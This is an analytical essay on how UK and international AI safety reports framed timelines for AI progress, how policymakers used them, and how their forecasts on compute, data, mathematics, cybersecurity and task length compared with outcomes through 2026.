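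Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, had written for the interim report about bias and about the languages and cultures that AI systems represent poorly. In *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems*, even Okolo (2024) repeated the report's sentence about slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress almost word for word and added little to it.

Her article gave far more space to bias and to the "AI divide" between the few countries that develop advanced AI and the rest. She discussed the trend towards larger models, but as a cause of unequal supply chains, energy use and climate damage. For many governments outside the US, Europe and China, these may well have been the more useful parts of the report, because a country with few AI chips and specialists has to deal with that shortage whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060.

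### The summits in Seoul and Paris

The UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told Computer Weekly that the interim report would play a substantial role in informing the discussions in Seoul. The leaders' declaration from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and research programmes. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of coordinating this scientific work.

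On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU's representative agreed a longer statement, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It included a plan to work out thresholds at which an AI model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. Governments could support all of this without choosing between the three speeds of progress, but one that expected extremely rapid progress would have wanted the thresholds finished much sooner than one that expected a slowdown.

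France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and one of its core aims was "public interest AI" (Dobbe, 2025, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*). The final statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, focused mostly on wider access, innovation, work and the environment. It had a short passage on trust and safety that commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It described AI's development as rapid but did not discuss how fast AI might improve in future.

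About 60 countries, including China and India, supported the statement, but the US and the UK did not sign it. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry.

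Neither refusal should be counted as a rejection of the International AI Safety Report. The UK had commissioned the report, still provided its secretariat, and wanted more on security in the statement. Vance came closer to rejecting the subject, but he didn't dispute any of the report's findings about the pace of AI. He called AI transformative and may well have expected it to improve quickly, but he objected to the policies that people usually propose when they expect this.

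The summit is better described as indifferent to the report. The report had come out 12 days earlier with a chair's note about an unexpected jump in AI performance, but the summit's final statement would have needed few changes if that jump hadn't happened. Governments can have good reasons to focus a summit on access and energy. But because the most important scientific input had so little effect on the agenda, the summit gives little evidence about whether the report persuaded anyone.

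### A Lords committee makes its own forecast

The clearest use of the timelines themselves was in the UK Parliament. In November 2023 Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser and head of GO-Science, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that she called the main discussion paper "a sort of call to arms" and her own office's annex, which set out what people on each side thought, "a piece of honest brokerage". She attributed the wide range of opinion to a lack of evidence, and said the next round of models would provide some of it.

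She also warned the peers not to assume that the debate divided companies from academics, because "that is not where the split lies". In the annex, GO-Science had judged that commercial interests very probably influenced industry figures' claims of imminent AGI. The two statements are compatible, since companies can exaggerate while many academics sincerely agree with them. But a peer who had read only the annex would trust early dates less than one who had read only her remarks.

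After hearing a range of opinion on the risks, Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked, "But where are we going to land?" She wanted warning indicators like those that governments use for pandemics. McLean replied that nobody could have these yet. She said she could describe in detail every step between a case of swine flu and a pandemic, but nobody had an engineer's description of the steps between today's AI and a catastrophe.

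*Large language models and generative AI*, published by a House of Lords committee in February 2024, recommended that the AI Safety Institute urgently assess the "engineering pathways to catastrophic risk" and the warning indicators. The wording is close to McLean's, and the committee cited her answer, so this is a rare case in which a recommendation can be traced fairly easily to official scientific advice.

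In its section on existential risk, the committee also wrote that some surveys of "industry respondents" predicted a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035. It cited the UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, in which DSIT had reported a chance of *more than* 10%. At least two of the three surveys behind the figure were of researchers who had published at machine learning conferences, many of whom worked at universities. Calling these researchers industry respondents makes their estimate look more like marketing.

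The figure was also out of date. The survey of 2,778 researchers published in January 2024 estimated a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027.

#### What "highly likely not" implies

The committee then made a dated forecast of its own, which the official summaries had avoided doing. It used three phrases from the intelligence analysts' probability yardstick. On that scale, they imply the following chances of an existential catastrophe from AI.

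| The committee's judgement | Chance of catastrophe on the yardstick |
|---|---|
| "Almost certain" not to happen within three years | 0–5% by early 2027 |
| "Highly likely" not to happen within a decade | 10–20% by early 2034 |
| A "remote chance" of happening | 0–5% at any time |

The second and third rows contradict each other, because a catastrophe can't be more likely to happen within ten years than to happen at all. The committee surely meant to reassure people, but a 10–20% chance of human extinction within a decade would be extremely alarming. GO-Science had made a similar mistake with "highly unlikely".

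The committee could have avoided this by using the survey estimate in its judgement about risk. It quoted the estimate in one paragraph and made the judgement in the next without connecting them. If a catastrophe requires human-level AI, and there is a 10% chance of such AI by 2035, the chance of a catastrophe by then can't be above 10%. If, for illustration, one in ten such cases ended in catastrophe, the chance would be 1%.

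The committee had also heard from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He thought that large language models weren't on the direct path to superintelligence, partly because they couldn't make and carry out long-term plans, but he couldn't say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. The committee was much more confident in its own judgement, "highly likely not within the next decade", and didn't explain why.

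The House of Lords committee reported that several witnesses had complained that worries about existential risk were a distraction, but said the government still had a duty to monitor every possibility. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* made the conclusion even stronger, reporting that the committee itself considered these worries an exaggerated distraction.

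When the Lords debated the report in November 2024, Lord Strasburger spoke of the "breakneck pace" of development, and a three-year guarantee did little to reassure him (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*).

By January 2026 some peers were discussing much shorter periods than the committee's decade. In a debate on the risks of AI systems, Lord Fairfax had suggested a five-year window. Cass (2026), in *AI Systems*, agreed with almost everything else he said but feared that the window might be shorter. She was most worried about superintelligence. Peers who speak in a debate on AI risk are more concerned than the average member, so this doesn't mean that the Lords as a whole had changed their minds. But no international report had given them a five-year figure. When official summaries leave out dates, politicians who need one use someone else's or make their own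 estimate, and it is harder for readers to find out what the date is based on.

### California and Brussels

Lawmakers and their advisers mostly used the international report as a list of risks. In June 2025 a group of experts published a report on frontier AI policy for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had asked for advice after vetoing an AI safety bill the previous September. The group adopted the international report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, so it did not have to defend a list of its own soon after the veto.

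The Californian experts noted how much models had improved since the veto. They argued, as in the evidence dilemma, that doing nothing would have very serious consequences if the people most worried about AI turned out to be right. They supported rules that would produce more evidence, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, which make sense at almost any speed of progress.

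The international report was neutral on policy, but Bengio, who led it, also helped to write rules for companies in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. He chaired the code's working group on technical measures against systemic risk, as Dobbe noted. This isn't improper, but it makes it hard to tell whether an idea reached the code through the report or directly through him.

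A company that signs the EU's code must estimate when it expects to develop a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. None of the reports dealt with timelines this way, and Bengio's team wouldn't include this kind of estimate among its findings. A company's estimate is easier to make because it covers only that company's next models and a defined set of capabilities. The company also knows its own plans, though it has a commercial interest in how regulators see them.

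Some governments republished the international reports. The UK hosts them, and Australia's industry department has put a Key Update on its website. Republication gives more officials access to the original passages on the pace of AI progress, including the qualifications that journalists leave out. It doesn't mean that the government agrees with the reports or has used them.

### The system-safety objection

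Roel Dobbe, who studies AI systems at Delft University of Technology, published the most detailed critique a week after the full report came out. He released it as a policy brief on 5 February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and it reached a wider academic audience in March. His main objection was that Bengio's team treated safety as a property of AI models. He drew on *system safety*, an engineering discipline associated with Nancy Leveson, in which people study the technology together with its users, its operators and the rules they follow. The argument has four steps:

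1. Safety depends on how all these parts behave together, so nobody can establish it by testing one part alone.
2. A reliable part can still do harm. An accurate facial recognition system is dangerous if a government uses it to persecute people.
3. An unreliable part can be safe. Weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.
4. A general-purpose model has no fixed setting or use, so a developer can't say what safe behaviour would require of it.

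Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that hospitals, airlines and others with lives at stake should often choose simpler systems. He credited Bengio's team with mentioning system safety, but pointed out that it was missing from the executive summary.

The first three steps are convincing. The fourth is too strong if it means that we can learn nothing about safety by testing a model. A model that can't help anyone design a biological weapon is safer in that respect wherever people use it, and developers can test for this before anyone builds a product on it. Manufacturers can make a product safer even if it has many uses, for example by making kitchen knives less likely to slip.

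His critique implies, though he didn't develop the point, that when a model becomes useful or dangerous depends on the people and institutions around it as well as on when it reaches some capability. Two hospitals could buy the same model on the same day and face quite different risks. An official who wants to know when to prepare therefore needs estimates of both adoption and capability, but the sections on future capabilities in the international reports estimate only capability.

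On scaling, Dobbe argued that bigger models aren't necessarily better and that pursuing size damages the environment. He acknowledged that Bengio's team had reported disagreement among experts, but thought the team had still put scaling at the centre. His main recent example was DeepSeek, whose developers had apparently used a cleverer design to match leading models on current tests with much less compute. He expected such savings to increase AI use, so total energy use might not fall.

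DeepSeek is good evidence that capability doesn't depend only on size, but it doesn't suggest that AI will improve more slowly. If developers need less compute for a given capability, they can reach it sooner with the chips they have. Someone could accept everything Dobbe wrote about the costs of scaling and still expect AGI sooner than they did before.

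## How the documents compare and how their claims have held up

The four main documents differ more in which part of AI's future they tried to forecast than in their underlying views about that future.

| | GO-Science paper (October 2023) | Interim report (May 2024) | January 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it forecasts, or whose forecasts it reports | Other people's dates for human-level AI | Training compute and efficiency to the end of 2026 | Training compute to 2030 | Compute, length of software tasks, four scenarios |
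| Furthest year in its forecasts of AI or its inputs | 2070 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Main evidence | Interviews, surveys, a forecasting platform | Published research, compute trends | The same, plus newer benchmark results | Time horizons, expert forecasts, OECD scenarios |
| How it expresses disagreement | A range of dates and two routes to AGI | Three undefined speeds | The same three speeds | Four described futures |
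| Probabilities | 50% dates from surveys; none of its own for AGI | None for the three speeds | None for the three speeds | Percentages for narrow questions; none for the scenarios |

The furthest year in the documents moved from 2070 to 2030 because the later ones stopped reporting dates for human-level AI. They projected measurable quantities instead, first training compute and then also the length of software tasks that AI can complete. These projections are easier to check, but ministers usually want to know about human-level AI.

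### Reasons to leave out a headline date

Any forecast year would depend heavily on how the capability is defined, and there is no agreed definition. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues lowered their threshold from 99% of paid tasks to 90%, the median forecast came forward by as much as 25 years. Most newspapers would report the year without the definition. Researchers have no agreed forecasting method either, so giving a year would also have meant choosing a method and defending it.

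Publishing a date based on what AI companies say is also a problem, because it lends a government's authority to people with a commercial interest in that date. Von der Leyen did this with her prediction for 2026.

A third reason has limited force and applies only to the international reports, which needed the support of about 30 countries. Naming a year for AGI would have given any unhappy government an easy excuse to disown the whole text. However, Bengio had the final say over the wording, and the panel only advised him. GO-Science also kept its dates out of the executive summary, even though it had no foreign governments to satisfy.

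### What a missing date costs

Governments often take years to act. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, while companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An official starting work now on something due in 2030 has to make an assumption about how capable AI will be by then. Without an official estimate, that assumption will come from news reports or a hunch.

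A range of dates is of little use without probabilities. Experts in two countries could both give answers that run from 2025 to never, while those in the first put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10% and those in the second put it at 60%. The two governments should make very different plans, but a summary that reported only the range would be the same for both.

Vague forecasts also can't be scored, so readers can't learn whether to trust the same forecasters more or less next time. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) could score several groups of forecasters because they had given numbers. The range "slow, rapid or extremely rapid" can't be scored in the same way.

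These arguments conflict less than they appear to. The case against giving a timeline is mostly a case against publishing a single year. It is much weaker against giving a probability for a carefully defined event, with a warning about how weakly the evidence supports that estimate.

### How climate scientists handle it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Bengio named as his inspiration, uses two scales. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. *Likelihood* is the probability of a defined outcome. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. The British intelligence yardstick uses different ranges, with "likely" meaning 55% to 75%.

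IPCC authors may base a likelihood on a formal survey of experts as well as on models. Bengio's team could therefore have used the same language in May 2024, taking the figures from the survey of 2,778 researchers:

> It is about as likely as not that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047 (low confidence).

A minister would learn much more from this than from the statement that experts "variously support the possibility" of three speeds. The "low confidence" label is essential, because the same survey's estimate was 2116 when respondents were asked about occupations instead of tasks.

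The IPCC's example also weakens the argument about needing many countries' support. The IPCC has nearly 200 member countries, and governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, yet the summaries are full of numbers.

The IPCC doesn't say how likely the world is to follow each emissions path, so GO-Science and the OECD can fairly cite it as a precedent for not giving their scenarios probabilities. But the IPCC does give a range within each scenario. In 2021, it projected warming of 2.1°C to 3.5°C by the end of the century on an intermediate path. The OECD paper gives a single figure, such as 48 hours or 576 hours, for the length of task that AI could complete in each of its middle scenarios.

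#### Where the analogy breaks down

Climate scientists forecast temperature, which they already measure. They can calculate how extra carbon dioxide traps heat, and several independent groups model the consequences. Nobody has an equation that relates training compute to AGI, and under the usual definitions of AGI, no simple measurement would show whether it has arrived.

People's choices are also harder to separate from the rest of an AI forecast than from a climate model, where they enter mainly through emissions. A few companies decide how fast to develop AI, and a forecast may itself influence them by attracting investment or prompting regulation. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits on their models and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model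 capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that he was eager to work on shared measures. A forecast that assumed no such agreement could be wrong even if its technical assumptions were correct.

A full IPCC assessment takes more than five years to write, which would be too slow for AI. The January 2025 report was already partly out of date when it appeared. An AI report in the IPCC's style would have to label most of its important findings "low confidence" and revise them often. That would still be better than giving no figures, though a single headline year would remain a bad idea.

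### Annex B's claims about 2025

Annex B, the UK government's security paper of October 2023, is the nearest British equivalent to the IPCC's approach. It uses defined terms for events with a deadline, so its forecasts are the easiest to check.

| Event by 2025 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Developers release larger, better language models | 95–100% | Happened |
| The pace of development slows | 25–35% | Did not happen |
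| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | 10–20% | Did not happen |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | 25–35% | Did not happen |

The second forecast was correct by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Open models were still six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

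This is a good record, but it is too short to show that the probabilities were right. If the three events that didn't happen were independent, the midpoints of their probability ranges imply about a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.85 × 0.7) that none of them would happen. A forecaster who had given each one a 5% chance would have looked even more accurate.

Other claims in the annex can't be scored. The UK government wrote that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content", without saying how large or how probable. It also called it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge, a prediction that is very hard to get wrong. It expected a sharp rise in the speed and scale of "some threats", which was the forecast that newspapers reported, but it gave no threshold.

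### Did training compute grow as projected?

The interim report projected that by the end of 2026 developers would be training some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models at the time. Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Whether that meets the projection depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline.

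| Starting point | Operations | Grok 4 is larger by | A run of 10²⁷ would be larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2, the largest run with a published figure in 2023 | 10²⁵ | 50x | 100x |
| GPT-4, on a common outside estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25x | 50x |
| The largest runs of 2023, as given in the interim report's section on energy | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10x | 20x |

The projection came true about 18 months early on the first baseline. Nobody is known to have come close on the third. The middle row may be the fairest test, but its result is still uncertain for the reason shown in the last column. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculates that Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations to train, based on how much compute Anthropic had. That would put the projection back on track.

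However, in December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. The Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The statement covers models that had advanced the frontier, but "most" leaves room for exceptions, as a commenter pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Those exceptions could include the strongest Claude models.

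The January 2025 projection, that developers would reach about 100 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2026, looks worse. Using the outside estimate of GPT-4's compute, that would be 2 × 10²⁷ operations. Every known training run has used less than a quarter of that, and even Greenblatt's guess is only half of it.

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 25-fold in 28 months, which is almost exactly the 4x a year that both reports assumed. If it had kept growing at that rate after July 2025, it would have reached about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Either developers stopped publishing enough for outsiders to notice the growth, or the largest single runs began growing more slowly, and there isn't enough public data to tell which.

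#### Compute told readers less than expected

AI improved faster than before even though the largest known training run did not grow. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ used less than five times as much compute. Most of its advantage over GPT-4 must have come from better data and methods, or from more compute when answering. McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, so uncounted compute in that stage can't explain the difference.

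Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI used more data for Grok 4's initial training than any other developer had, but evaluators didn't rate the model markedly above smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

Developers spend heavily to find those improvements. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to things like experiments and synthetic data. A projection of the largest training run therefore covers a fairly small part of the effort.

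The Bengio report was right to include a projection for efficiency and to note that cheap improvements after training could matter a great deal. But its compute figure was larger and more memorable, and an official who used it to judge how fast AI would improve would have been tracking the wrong input.

### Did the text run out?

GO-Science cited an estimate that demand for high-quality text would overtake supply by 2026. In May 2024, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI softened the warning, reporting that some people expected shortages to slow scaling by 2030.

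Anthropic and OpenAI have both published evidence about a possible shortage of good training text. Such a shortage should first appear as a flattening curve of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan's charts show loss still falling over time at both companies. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model's loss was well below that of earlier models.

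The feared consequence hasn't arrived, but the estimate could still have been right. Developers may have run short of fresh text and got round the problem with synthetic data, repeated passes over existing text, or better methods. A bottleneck date is a forecast of when developers will need a workaround, not of whether they will find one.

GO-Science had named four developments that could make the current approach falter, and by December 2026 none had done so:

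- **A shortage of compute.** The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly 6x of 2023, but still fast.
- **Scaling laws levelling off.** Pretraining loss is still falling.
- **A shortage of data.** Any shortage has not stopped that fall.
- **Slow adoption.** OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd.

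Hardware also improved faster than the interim report suggested. The report put the improvement in chips' price and energy performance at about 30% a year. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023.

### What AI could not do in May 2024

Bengio's team reported that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not then do several things, including household tasks and "developing entirely novel complex ideas". It also found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity work. These claims described AI at the time, so later progress doesn't make them wrong, but it does show how long a reader could safely rely on them.

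#### New ideas

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. Their median answer, Todd reports, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Live Science covered it that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

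Two blog posts from November 2026 give further examples. Fields Medalist Terence Tao wrote about a heavily AI-assisted proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even with no outside force. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

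Aaronson's example is the better test of the May 2024 judgement, because Buckmaster and Alpöge contributed to the proof that Tao described. In any ordinary sense of its words, the judgement held for less than two and a half years. A sceptic can say that a proof built from known techniques isn't "entirely" novel, but few human mathematicians would meet that standard, and specialists had failed to prove VP ≠ VNP for more than four decades.

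#### Cybersecurity

The judgement on cybersecurity became outdated at about the same time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser without human help. Each attack cost about $1,000. The model studied security patches that hadn't yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws those patches fixed.

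Working from a patch is easier than discovering an unknown flaw because the patch shows an attacker roughly where to look. It is still sophisticated work, and anyone can download the model. The best closed models were about half a year ahead, so they could probably have done it by the spring of 2026.

#### Housework

AI has progressed more slowly at physical work. In the OECD's figures for 2025, AI could control a simulated robot arm for tasks of only 1.8 minutes at a 50% success rate, and that length was doubling every six months. If the trend held from August 2025, it would have reached about 11 minutes by December 2026. Many chores take less time than that, but a kitchen is much messier than a simulation, and a robot that fails half the time isn't useful. The judgement about physical work has probably held up better than the other two, although the trend gives no reason to expect it to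 hold for long.

### The 2026 report was overtaken within months

Bengio's team published the 2026 report in February 2026. At the report's seven-month doubling rate, the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time would have grown from just under half an hour in August 2025 to three hours in about April 2027. Todd reports that it reached three hours in April 2026, two months after publication and a year ahead of the trend. That implies the length doubled about every three months, faster than the roughly four months that the First Key Update had implied for tasks that AI completes 50% of the time.

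One of the report's expert forecasts did even worse. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of a set of FrontierMath problems by 2030, but according to Todd, the best FrontierMath score was 94% by September 2026.

### Todd's scores for the forecasters

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

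| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
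| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

Todd gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can mean a large one is close.

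There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these scores. Todd scored his own work as well as other people's, and had publicly argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Most of the questions concern benchmarks and revenue, where AI companies do best. The misses also aren't independent, since one mistake about the trend would produce nearly all of them.

Forecasters did better in a separate exercise, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts for software engineering and computer use were also fairly close. They missed by more on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters can apparently predict well a year ahead, but Todd's examples suggest that they did much worse when they had to decide whether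 a recent acceleration would continue.

Company leaders' forecasts did well against eighteen months of benchmark scores, even though the UK government's GO-Science paper had warned that commercial incentives were very probably shaping what industry figures said. An official who had heavily discounted those forecasts would have ended up further from the truth. But the benchmark scores are a narrow test and don't show that the leaders' dates for AGI are right. The staff who told GO-Science that AGI was possible within 5 to 10 years gave a forecast that runs until 2033.

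### Which end of the range was nearer?

What happened fell within the documents' ranges, but the ranges were so wide that this is little evidence of forecasting skill. GO-Science's experts gave dates ranging from 2025 to never. The international reports described three possible speeds of progress, which together excluded only a halt.

The slowest forecasts have held up badly. Some experts in the interim report thought a slowdown "by far most likely", but progress sped up. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. GO-Science's survey dates of 2040 to 2068 haven't been proved wrong yet, but they come from the same research community that expected a result to take until 2054 when it took less than two years. That is a good reason to trust the survey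 dates less.

The record to December 2026 falls between "rapid" and "extremely rapid", and it is much closer to "extremely rapid" in mathematics and programming than in physical work. If "extremely rapid" means AI that matches experts at almost any cognitive task, it doesn't quite fit the record. Such a system would probably have had visible effects on employment and GDP by now, though companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

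Whether progress reaches the fastest speed depends largely on how much AI helps to build its successors, a subject the interim report covered in one paragraph. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so whoever writes the next official summary will have to take much of this finding on trust.
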